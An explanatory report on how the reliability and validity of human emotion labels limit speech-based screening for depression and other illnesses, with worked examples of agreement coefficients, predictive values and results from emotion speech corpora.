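# How the reliability of human emotion labels limits speech-based clinical screening

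## What is speech emotion recognition, and how is it used to screen for illness?

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the automatic assignment of emotion categories or scores to recorded speech. The field began in the 1990s as a branch of speech processing. Early researchers, with human-machine interaction in mind, measured properties such as pitch and loudness and looked for statistical links between them and the speaker's emotional state. Neural networks now do much of the measuring, and some researchers have turned to medical uses. *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* (Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on depression, suicide risk and psychotic disorders.

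The idea behind speech-based screening is that some illnesses change how people sound. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* (Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reports that depressed speakers tend to talk more slowly, with flatter pitch and loudness. A program that detected such changes in a phone call could point a clinician towards people who need a proper assessment. The program has to learn from examples, though, and a person has to label each one.

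### One recording, from listeners to score

*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-year effort to divide podcasts into short clips and label each one for emotion, which produced 267,905 clips totaling 409 hours. Each clip lasts between 2.75 and 11 seconds, because a shorter clip gives a listener too little to judge by and the emotion may change during a longer one.

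In one such clip, a woman might say "I suppose we'll have to start again." At least five listeners hear it, crowd workers in the project's early years and trained students later. Each picks the one category that fits best: anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt or neutral. A listener who thinks none of these fits can choose "other" and type a word. Most category systems in the field are similar. The best known, from the psychologist Paul Ekman, has the first six emotions listed above, and Robert Plutchik's adds trust and anticipation.

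The listeners also rate the clip from 1 to 7 on valence (negative to positive) and arousal (calm to excited). Researchers who describe emotion by degree use this pair of scales most often, though much of the field relies on categories instead. Sadness is usually low on both scales, anger is negative but high in arousal, and contentment is positive and calm. The corpus has a third scale, dominance, from weak to strong. The scales record differences that categories miss, such as the large gap in arousal between cold anger and shouted anger. Finally, the listeners tick every other emotion they notice on a longer list of sixteen. That list includes "depression", which records only that a listener thought the speaker sounded depressed.

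Suppose three listeners choose sadness, one chooses neutral and one chooses contempt. The researchers can use the plurality label, which is the category with the most votes (here sadness), or the vote distribution, which is 60% sadness, 20% neutral and 20% contempt. If the top categories tie, as in a split of two, two and one, the clip goes into a "no agreement" class, which contains 48,180 clips, or 18% of the corpus. For the scales, the researchers take the mean, so valence ratings of 2, 3, 3, 2 and 4 become 2.8.

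Next, a model learns to predict the combined label from the sound. Busso and colleagues started from networks such as WavLM, which had already learned general patterns of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio, and trained them further on the labelled clips. The network converts the sound wave into a series of numbers, and a small final layer turns those into a probability for each category. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the labelled category. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the label is sadness and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.9, it is 0.11. Researchers can also use the vote distribution as the target, called a soft label, and the penalty is then lowest when the model gives sadness 0.6. Omidi and Hansen (2026), in *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, train the same network both ways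 on this corpus.

Finally, the team tests the model on clips it held back from training. It keeps speakers in the test clips out of the training clips as far as it can identify them, because training on a speaker's voice could raise the model's score. One test set has 400 clips for each of the eight categories, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best model matched the plurality label on 37.3% of these clips. For the scales, Busso and colleagues use the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only when predictions equal the averaged ratings and falls when they are too high, too low or too bunched together. The same model scored 0.63 for both valence and arousal.

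Even with the same labels, a model's measured performance depends on the choice of score. Another test set keeps the natural imbalance of the corpus, with 12,457 neutral clips and 348 fearful ones. On this set, the model scored 0.394 by a measure that pools all clips and 0.297 by one that weights every category equally. The second score is lower because the model did worse on the rare emotions.

All these numbers measure agreement with listeners. If the model answers "neutral" for the imagined clip, that counts as an error, although one listener in five gave the same answer. If the woman was actually bored, "sadness" still counts as correct.

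### Reliability and validity

An emotion label can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

If five friends guess a stranger's age from a photograph and all say about 40, their guesses are reliable. But if the stranger is 55, the guesses are not valid, and asking five more friends who read faces the same way will not help. If the guesses range from 25 to 70, no single guess is very informative, whatever the stranger's age. Similarly, when five listeners all label a speech clip as sad, their labels reliably record how the clip sounds to people, but they don't establish what the speaker felt or whether she is ill.

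### Two routes from voice to illness

The indirect route estimates emotion first and infers illness from the estimate. Lombardo and colleagues describe a 2022 study of this kind by Lasse Hansen and colleagues, who trained a model to tell happy speech from sad speech on three emotion datasets in German and English. They then ran it on recorded interviews with 40 people in a first episode of major depression and 42 healthy controls. At the first visit, the estimated probability of sounding sad was 0.70 for the patients and 0.23 for the controls. The 95% intervals were wide, at 0.38 to 0.90 for patients and 0.10 to 0.47 for controls. For the 25 patients who later went into remission, the estimated probability was 0.25.

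In the study, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.71. This is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This screening method depends on two human judgements. Whoever labelled the emotional speech decided what "sad" sounds like, and clinicians decided who was depressed. Errors in the emotion labels affect every later step, and even a perfect sadness detector would fail if depressed people did not sound sad.

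The direct route is to train a model on questionnaire scores or diagnoses, which requires no emotion labels. For depression, the usual questionnaire is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9). People rate how often they have had each symptom in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and 10 or more is the usual screening cutoff. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth item, on suicidal or self-injurious thoughts, so its maximum is 24. Researchers often prefer it when nobody can follow up on a worrying answer.

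Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested a commercial model of this type on calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. Ellipsis Health, which makes the model, had trained it on speech paired with PHQ-8 scores, and also ran the analysis. One part of the model analyzes the sound and another the words. The case managers had read the questionnaire aloud during the calls, so the company's staff first masked that part of the audio and cut it from the transcripts. On 671 calls whose scores the company had not seen, the predictions were off by 4.06 points on average, and a PHQ-8 severity band is five points wide. Predicting the average score for everybody would have been off by roughly five points, since scores in this group had a standard deviation of 6.0. The model did better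 at separating higher scorers from lower scorers, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.83 depending on the cutoff.

The human judgement here comes from the patient, who answers set questions, whereas in other direct systems it comes from a clinician. *Natural language processing for mental health interventions* (Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues, 2023) examined 102 studies, mainly of text, and found that models learned from clinicians' ratings in 31 studies, patients' self-reports in 29 and annotations by other raters in 26.

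A direct model depends on its questionnaire, including the questionnaire's errors. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* reports a model with an AUC of 0.645 against a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale but 0.510, close to chance, against the PHQ-8, using the same recordings from the same pregnant participants.

The literature does not separate the two routes very well, and its terms can be misleading. Jordan and colleagues use "direct SER" for studies that explicitly recognise emotion, which this report calls the indirect route. They use "indirect SER" for studies that borrow acoustic measurements from emotion research but never label an emotion, and they find that most mental health work is of this kind. Lombardo and colleagues count four studies in their review as using an emotion recognition model. Going by their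 own descriptions, only the one by Lasse Hansen and colleagues estimated an emotion. The other three fed standard sets of acoustic measurements into models of schizophrenia or depression. So a good result reported as "speech emotion recognition" often provides no evidence about emotion labels.

*SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between training a model on depression labels and training it on emotion labels. The researchers froze twelve existing audio models and trained one simple layer on top of each for each of 27 tasks. Trained directly on depression labels, the best of the twelve reached an AUC of 0.65 on a test set of 56 people, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.82, which includes chance level (0.5). A layer trained only to separate negative from other emotions, then applied unchanged to the depression recordings, reached 0.74 to 0.75. These scores are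 not directly comparable, because the second test used the whole depression dataset of 275 people. The direct approach also had just 163 recordings to learn from, far fewer than a company like Ellipsis can collect.

### What a positive result means

Screening means testing people who have not reported symptoms, or who have not yet been assessed, to find those who should get a fuller examination. Two numbers describe the test itself: sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. For example, a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Karlin and colleagues complain that speech studies often report sensitivity alone. Reporting an AUC is not enough either, because it averages over all possible cutoffs, and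 a clinic has to pick one.

A person who gets a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on the test and also on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition. Take 100 people of whom 10 are depressed, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity:

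| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Cleared | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The test flags 26 people and 8 of them are depressed, so about 31% of positives are true. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

which here is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18). If half the group were depressed, the same test would be right about 80% of its positives. Many research samples are close to that half, because researchers recruit patients and controls in similar numbers. Karlin and colleagues' callers were not a general population either: their average PHQ-8 score, 10.9, was already above the screening cutoff.

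To fill in the table, researchers also need to know who is depressed. They decide this using a reference standard, which is the questionnaire, interview or diagnosis they judge the test against. When that standard is the PHQ-8, the "depressed" column contains everyone who scored 10 or more, whether or not they are depressed.

Developers are nevertheless applying these methods to many kinds of speech. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026) presents a model that analyzes only the sound of speech, not the words, and converts its output into scores on the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* tests screening on voice messages from Brazilian Portuguese speakers, who described their past week or counted from one to ten.

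Researchers have also tried to detect schizophrenia from speech. Landon (2026), in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis*, reports on a Dutch team that measured 88 features of the voice, including loudness and the length of pauses, in 142 people whom psychiatrists had already diagnosed and 142 healthy controls. The resulting program told the two groups apart with 86.2% accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity were both 86% and the program were used in a population where one person in 100 has schizophrenia, about 6% of the people it flagged would have the illness. That share would be much higher among people whom a doctor already suspects of having schizophrenia, but they are harder to tell apart than patients and healthy volunteers, so the 86.2% accuracy may not hold for them.

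## Does an emotion label record what a speaker felt, meant to express or seemed to feel?

Imagine that the woman who said "I suppose we'll have to start again" was a podcast host whose recording had just failed. She was irritated, but she didn't want her guest to feel bad, so she tried to sound amused. Most listeners heard sadness. Irritation is the felt emotion, amusement the intended emotion and sadness the perceived emotion. A dataset could give any of the three as the correct label for this clip.

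What a label records usually depends on how researchers got the recording. If they asked an actor to say a line angrily, they label it "anger", which is the intended emotion. Podcasts and phone calls come with no such instruction, so researchers ask listeners what emotion they hear, and the label records the perceived emotion. To learn the felt emotion, they have to ask the speaker, and few do. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, object to calling both instructions and listeners' judgements "ground truth", since they record different things.

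### Why agreement among listeners is not enough

Five listeners can agree that a speaker is sad when the speaker is actually irritated. One reason is that people who grow up around similar voices learn similar rules, for example that a quiet, slow voice is a sad one. When such a rule is wrong about a speaker, everyone who uses it makes the same mistake.

On a scale such as valence, each listener's rating can be written as

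rating = felt valence + shared error + individual error

Listeners disagree only because their individual errors differ. Averaging many ratings shrinks the effect of these individual errors towards zero but does not reduce the error that all listeners share. Listeners can therefore agree perfectly no matter how large their shared error is.

Atias and Aviezer (2020), in *Real-life and posed vocalizations to lottery wins differ fundamentally*, seem to have found a large gap between what speakers felt and what listeners heard. According to the Azrieli Foundation's *What Your Voice Reveals—or Doesn’t Reveal—About Your Feelings*, 200 people rated the vocal reactions of 153 Israeli lottery winners from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). The prizes ranged from about $5,000 to $130,000. Listeners heard the reactions to smaller wins as positive and those to larger wins as negative.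 When amateur actors performed reactions to a win, listeners heard all of them as positive. Assuming that the people with the biggest prizes were happy, the average rating of their reactions was on the wrong side of the scale. These were outbursts, though, and in ordinary conversation the words would have helped listeners judge the emotion.

### How well listeners hear what actors intend

The match between intended and perceived emotion is the easiest to measure, because researchers know which emotion they asked for. Hjuler, Skat-Rørdam and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 people with acting experience for *EmoTale*, a Danish corpus. The speakers performed five deliberately dull sentences, such as "The tablecloth is lying on the fridge", in neutral, angry, sad, happy and bored tones, producing 450 recordings in Danish and 350 in English. They prepared by recalling a time when they had felt the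 emotion strongly, so some may have felt it while speaking, but they weren't asked whether they did.

Hjuler and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two annotators' labels had kappas of 0.75 and 0.85 with the instructed emotion, and 0.71 with each other. Since the five emotions occur equally often, chance agreement with the instructed emotion is 20%, so the annotators named that emotion for about 80% and 88% of the recordings.

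That is a good result, but the annotators also wrote the paper and knew which five emotions to expect. Outside listeners tend to do worse. Hjuler and colleagues cite a 1997 Danish corpus, also with five emotions, in which listeners were right 67.3% of the time. Individual listeners did about as well on the acted Italian recordings that Giordano and colleagues studied.

Acting also makes the task easier than it is in daily life. In *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) review evidence that posed speech differs acoustically from spontaneous speech and that actors may fall back on stereotypes. They add that many teams discard recordings whose emotion a small group of judges fails to recognise. Emo-DB, a widely used German corpus, includes only recordings whose emotion more than 80% of listeners identified correctly. High agreement in such a corpus is partly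 a result of this selection.

### Asking the speakers

Busso and Narayanan (2008) made an early comparison between speakers' and listeners' emotion labels in *The expression and perception of emotions*. They used IEMOCAP, a set of filmed conversations between pairs of actors that researchers still use for training and testing. Six of the ten actors later labelled their own emotions in their improvised scenes, using the same software as six outside evaluators. Both groups watched the video and heard the sound.

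In an earlier tally, the actors' labels matched the evaluators' majority label 60% of the time, compared with 79% for the evaluators' own labels. The comparison was unfair because the evaluators' votes had determined the majority. Busso and Narayanan instead measured how adding each person's labels to the others' changed kappa, a measure of agreement. Kappa fell for all six actors, by an average of 0.022, and rose for four of the six evaluators.

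They also used entropy, which measures how spread out a set of votes is. If a line gets two votes for happiness, one for excitement and one for surprise, the entropy is 1.5 bits, and another vote for happiness lowers it to 1.37. Adding an evaluator raised the entropy by 0.113 on average, and adding an actor raised it by 0.215.

The actors and evaluators disagreed mostly about categories. When both groups rated valence, arousal and dominance, the actors' ratings were no further from the evaluators' than the evaluators' were from everyone else's. But the actors chose "other" for 9.6% of their lines, compared with 1.4% for the evaluators, and typed in words such as "irritation" and "curious". The actors also tended to reserve a category like anger for more extreme levels of valence and arousal. Some of the disagreement may have been about what the words mean rather than what happened in the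 scene.

It is also unclear what the actors were reporting in their self-assessments, since someone improvising a quarrel may not be angry. Busso and Narayanan assumed that the self-assessments were close to the intended emotion, which is more cautious than treating them as a record of feeling.

### Can a model trained on listeners predict what speakers report?

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on listeners' labels and tested them on speakers' own labels. The training data came from an earlier release of the podcast corpus, which had 151,654 clips. For testing, they used the only two audio datasets they knew of in which speakers had rated their own valence and arousal (which they call activation).

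One dataset, IEMOCAP, supplied 2,411 clips averaging 4.3 seconds, which the actors rated after watching the recordings of themselves. The other, MuSE, has 273 unacted English monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers rated their own valence and arousal straight after each monologue. Listeners rated 2,648 shorter segments of the monologues, averaging 12.5 seconds.

The table gives concordance correlation coefficients, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement. WavLM, the audio model, was trained only on the podcasts. For MuSE, the comparisons with self-reports use whole monologues.

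| | IEMOCAP valence | IEMOCAP arousal | MuSE valence | MuSE arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' labels against self-reports | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| WavLM against listeners' labels | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| WavLM against self-reports | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

On MuSE, WavLM predicted listeners' ratings of arousal fairly well but speakers' own ratings hardly at all. Models that used transcripts instead of audio did little better on the speakers' ratings, and no model scored above 0.13 on them. Valence was easier to predict. Longformer, a text model, scored 0.32, and gpt-oss-20B, a general-purpose language model not trained on the task, scored 0.34.

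El-Tawil and colleagues also trained the podcast models further on the self-reports from IEMOCAP. Longformer's valence score on MuSE rose slightly to 0.34, but WavLM's fell from 0.26 to 0.04. They suspect that what WavLM learned from actors did not apply to people speaking for themselves.

Self-reported arousal was unpredictable only on MuSE, although El-Tawil and colleagues describe it as unpredictable in their abstract. On IEMOCAP, WavLM scored 0.53 against self-reports, just 0.07 below its score against listeners. They think the timing of the self-reports explains much of the difference between the two datasets. An actor who watches a recording of herself judges it partly from the outside, as a listener does, whereas the MuSE speakers had only just stopped talking. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in acting and in length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect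 of timing.

Going by the first row of the table, a model that copied the MuSE listeners perfectly would have scored 0.35 against speakers' self-reported valence, about the same as the best models already did. For arousal, a perfect copy would have done worse than chance. More training on labels of this kind would make a model better at imitating listeners but would be unlikely to bring its ratings closer to the speakers' own. IEMOCAP left more room for improvement, since listeners matched self-reported valence at 0.78 and no model got beyond 0.42.

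### Does it help if the subject matters to the speaker?

Appraisal theory holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate events, including whether an event matters to them. El-Tawil and colleagues reasoned that speakers might show their feelings more openly when talking about something important to them. They had gpt-oss-20B rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5, based partly on whether the content was real or hypothetical, and personal or external. The researchers checked a random tenth of the ratings for obvious errors.

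Valence predictions matched the labels much more closely as significance rose. Arousal was left out because it was too unreliable. On MuSE, gpt-oss-20B's predictions scored 0.8 against self-reports at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but close to zero at levels 1 and 2. The corresponding scores on IEMOCAP were 0.7, 0.65 and roughly 0.25.

This result calls for caution because nobody asked the speakers what mattered to them. The same language model also rated the significance and made the predictions, so the samples it rated highly may be those in which people state their feelings plainly.

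The coefficient also tends to rise when the true scores are more spread out. A group with many very happy and very unhappy monologues would have a higher coefficient even if the model's errors were just as large. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence (0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP), but this does not rule the problem out, because the happy and unhappy extremes would cancel out in the correlation.

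Even if the effect is real, it is stronger evidence about words than about voices, because the text models consistently beat WavLM at a given level of significance. Words can also fail to convey an emotion to a reader. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares participants' own emotion labels with those of outside annotators for written customer-service chats. For admiration, fear and relief, more than 70% of the labels came from the participant alone.

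### Do expressions reveal emotions at all?

Some psychologists doubt that observers can reliably infer emotions from expressions, even when their labels agree. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that emotions such as anger and fear each have a facial expression from which others can read them. To infer anger from a scowl, an observer needs to know how likely a scowling person is to be angry, but experiments often measure how likely an angry person is to scowl.

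How often people scowl when angry can differ greatly from how often a scowl comes from anger, for the same reason that most positive screening results can be wrong. If people are angry 5% of the time, and scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 10% of their other moments, only about 14% of scowls come from anger.

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for reading an emotion from an expression. People must make the expression often enough when they have the emotion, and seldom otherwise. The pattern must hold across situations and cultures. There must also be good grounds for believing that the person really is in that state, a condition they say researchers almost never test. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but not consistently or exclusively enough to diagnose an emotion from a face. They think facial movements have meaning, but that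 the meaning depends on context, and they want researchers to speak of "agreement" among observers rather than "accuracy".

Their review is about faces, so it can't settle the matter for voices. Barrett extends the argument to them in *More evidence against the classical view of emotion*, where she includes vocal acoustics among the features that vary from one instance of anger to the next. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues independently support this. They reviewed research since 1996 and found no consensus on which acoustic pattern belongs to each emotion, even though researchers have measured steadily more features. They call the idea of an acoustic signature for every emotional state "illusory".

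Context also changes what people hear, at least in sounds without words. In *Do nonlinear vocal phenomena signal negative valence or high emotion intensity?*, listeners rated screams from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). The same screams averaged 75 when the scenario was a lottery win and 27 when it was a ghost chase. *Loud and unclear* reports that listeners confuse the sounds of joyful reunions with those of fearful encounters, and that the confusion grows with emotional intensity.

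Researchers who study vocal emotion can reply that listeners still recognise emotions well. Laukka and Elfenbein pooled 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44, in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*. Listeners recognised many emotions in voices from other cultures at above-chance rates, but did better with voices from their own. In *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language*, German and Hebrew speakers who did not know each other's language could tell anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral speech apart by tone of voice alone, which suggests that vocal expression is not purely a local convention.

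Listeners can recognize an emotion in someone's voice even if it has no unique vocal signature. One angry person may shout while another goes quiet and clipped, and a listener can learn both patterns. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues accept that people use vocal cues with apparent ease, even though nobody has established how the cues map onto emotions. The debate about faces has a similar middle position. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a commentary on the Barrett review in which Tracy and others note that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions.

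Much of the evidence on the two sides concerns different questions. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues point out that researchers typically record people they have asked to perform an emotion. An answer then counts as correct if it matches the request, so high recognition shows that listeners can hear what a speaker means to express. Barrett's challenge is about what the speaker feels. The lottery recordings test this more directly, and they support her view for intense outbursts. MuSE comes closest to testing this in ordinary speech, and its listeners judged valence modestly well but could not judge arousal.

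### The limits of self-report

All of this uses the speaker's own account as the measure of feeling, and that account can be wrong. People may not know what they feel, as Busso and Narayanan acknowledge, or they may have forgotten or prefer not to say. A single rating also has to sum up two minutes in which their mood may have changed, and PHQ-9 answers have to sum up two weeks.

People also use scales differently. One speaker may take "excited" to mean enthusiastic and another to mean tense, and some people avoid the ends of any scale. Busso and Narayanan adjusted for part of this by rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread. El-Tawil and colleagues converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1, which doesn't remove these differences between people. The remaining differences could have lowered the scores on MuSE even if the voices did reveal the feelings.

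Checking a self-report is hard because there is only one person to ask. With five listeners, researchers can calculate how far they agree. They could ask the speaker twice, but she might just repeat her first answer, or her feelings might have changed. The near-zero result for arousal on MuSE could therefore be because the voice reveals little about how excited people feel, or because people may be poor at rating their own excitement.

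## How much do listeners agree about emotion in speech?

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of clips to which two listeners give the same label. It can mislead because listeners sometimes agree by chance. Two people who call nearly every clip neutral will match most of the time, even if neither is paying attention. Researchers therefore usually report an agreement coefficient, which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

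### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two listeners judge the same 100 clips, and each calls 20 of them sad. They agree on 80 clips:

| | Second listener: sad | Second listener: not sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listener: sad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First listener: not sad | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If their judgements were unrelated, both would say "sad" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of clips and both would say "not sad" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa is

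kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The listeners could have beaten chance by up to 0.32, and they beat it by 0.12. Kappa is negative when listeners agree less often than chance would predict.

A low value makes sense for these two listeners. Of the 30 clips that at least one of them called sad, they agreed on only 10. Most of their 80% agreement comes from clips that neither called sad.

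Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If the listeners had still agreed on 80 clips but each had called 50 sad, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. If each had called only 10 sad, with the same number of agreements, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa −0.11.

Cohen's kappa works only for two listeners. Fleiss's kappa handles more by counting how many pairs of listeners agree. In the podcast clip imagined earlier, three listeners chose sadness, one chose neutral and one chose contempt. Three of the ten possible pairs match, so agreement on the clip is 0.3. Researchers average this figure over all clips, calculate chance agreement from how often listeners used each category overall, and put both numbers into the formula above. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) notes that Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for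 every clip.

### When nearly all the ratings are the same

*UrduSpeech* (Nafees ul Haq, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 156 hours of Urdu recordings, transcribed and annotated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six native speakers checked 180 clips and rated seven aspects of them from 1 to 5, including audio quality, transcript accuracy and the emotional annotation. These ratings measure quality rather than emotion, but they show what happens to kappa when almost everybody gives the same answer.

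The average rating was 4.64, and 92.78% of ratings were 4 or 5. Fleiss's kappa was only 0.141, although raters were within one point of each other 87.67% of the time. Nafees ul Haq and colleagues attribute the low value to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa can be low despite high observed agreement. Lopsided ratings do push kappa down, because they raise the agreement expected by chance and leave raters little room to exceed it.

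The figure of 87.67% is not good evidence of agreement either. Any two ratings of 4 or 5 are within one point of each other. If two raters had given their usual scores without listening, both would have chosen 4 or 5 about 86% of the time (0.9278 squared), so their near-agreement was hardly better than chance. The raters also differed in strictness, with averages ranging from 4.12 to 4.95. Nafees ul Haq and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 in their abstract, but this comes from only one of three sets of clips.

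With so few poor clips in the sample, it is hard to tell whether these people would agree about which clips are poor. The same difficulty arises with emotion when most of the speech is neutral. Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and is less sensitive to imbalance. For the 100 clips above, AC1 is 0.71, nearly twice the value of kappa, but the listeners still agreed on only 10 of the 30 clips that at least one of them called sad.

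### Agreement on a scale

Kappa in its basic form treats all mismatches alike. On a valence scale from 1 to 7, ratings of 2 and 3 would count as just as much of a disagreement as ratings of 2 and 7. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the gap into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For categories, a pair of labels adds 0 to the disagreement if they match and 1 if they don't. For a scale with equal steps, the pair adds the squared difference, so labels of 2 and 3 add 1, while labels of 2 and 7 add 25. Alpha works with any number of listeners, even if they don't all label every clip, which is useful when thousands of crowd workers label a few clips each.

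With two listeners and simple categories, alpha is very close to Cohen's kappa. For the 100 clips above, alpha is 0.378. When the labels are numbers, alpha depends on how the researcher interprets them. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers and 12 items. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are only names for categories, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are points on a scale with equal steps.

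Another option for scales is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between clips. The rest comes from differences between listeners and from random error. If the clips account for half of the variation, the intraclass correlation is 0.5. This describes a single listener's rating. The average of several ratings is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out:

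reliability of an average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the reliability of one listener's rating and k is the number of listeners. With r = 0.5 and five listeners, the average has a reliability of 0.83. An intraclass correlation may describe one rating or an average, so a paper needs to state which it reports.

It also needs to state whether constant differences between listeners count as disagreement. If one person always rates valence a point higher than another, they rank the clips identically but never give the same number. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, tends to be higher than the other coefficients because it measures the reliability of averaged ratings and ignores constant differences.

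### Two corpora from the same podcasts

An average of 5.4 listeners labeled each clip in the MSP-Podcast corpus. For the choice among emotion categories, Busso and colleagues report a kappa of 0.411, which they consider high for natural speech and eight categories. They call it Fleiss's kappa in the text and Cohen's in a table, but only Fleiss's suits this many listeners.

If individual votes were spread across the categories in the same way as the plurality labels, two listeners would agree by chance on about 24% of clips, and a score of 0.411 would mean that they chose the same category for about 55%.

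These listeners probably agreed with each other more than an ordinary group would. Busso and colleagues removed 430 crowd workers whose labels agreed poorly with other people's, and had students redo the work. The students received weekly reports comparing their agreement with their colleagues'. Those whose agreement fell below a threshold had to practise on clips they had labelled differently from the others, and saw the others' answers afterwards.

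On the scales, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.508 for valence and 0.441 for arousal, but agreement varied widely between parts of the corpus. Busso and colleagues usually used emotion recognition models to find emotional clips to label. For one test set, they instead labelled every suitable clip from 117 podcasts, so it has more neutral speech. The table below includes this test set and the one with 400 clips for each category.

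| | Whole corpus | No search for emotional clips | Equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clips labelled neutral | 30% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Kappa for categories | 0.411 | 0.294 | 0.510 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for valence | 0.508 | 0.228 | 0.593 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for arousal | 0.441 | 0.205 | 0.610 |

Busso and colleagues attribute the low values in the middle column to listeners being less certain about neutral speech. Part of the drop may be arithmetic, as in the Urdu example. When most clips sound neutral, chance agreement on categories is high, and there are few real differences in valence and arousal for listeners to agree about. The top categories tied in 19% of these clips and 18% of the whole corpus, so by that crude measure listeners were hardly more divided than usual. The balanced set also has an advantage because it contains no clips with tied votes.

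The middle column may be the most relevant to screening, because people calling a clinic or a health plan are unlikely to express anger, fear, disgust and surprise in equal measure.

*MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) used 310 longer conversations from the same podcasts. Listeners moved a joystick to rate how positive (valence) or excited (arousal) the speech sounded from moment to moment, on a scale from −100 to 100. They rated one quality at a time and did not label emotion categories. The target was at least six listeners for each part of a conversation. The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.849 for valence and 0.758 for arousal.

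These values look much better than MSP-Podcast's 0.508 and 0.441, but they describe averaged ratings. The formula for the reliability of an average allows a rough comparison, assuming five listeners per clip in MSP-Podcast and six in MSP-Conversation:

| | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast, one listener (published) | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MSP-Conversation, one listener (converted) | 0.48 | 0.34 |
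| MSP-Podcast, average of five (converted) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MSP-Conversation, average of six (published) | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Most of the apparent advantage disappears. The comparison is only approximate because Krippendorff's alpha counts constant differences between listeners as disagreement and Cronbach's alpha does not. The calculation is also uncertain because Martinez-Lucas and colleagues define k as the number of moments at which they sampled the joystick, rather than the number of listeners. That would make k 3,000 for a five-minute recording. This is probably a mistake, since alpha would then be close to 1 even if listeners barely agreed. If their k was more than six listeners, the figures for one listener would be even lower.

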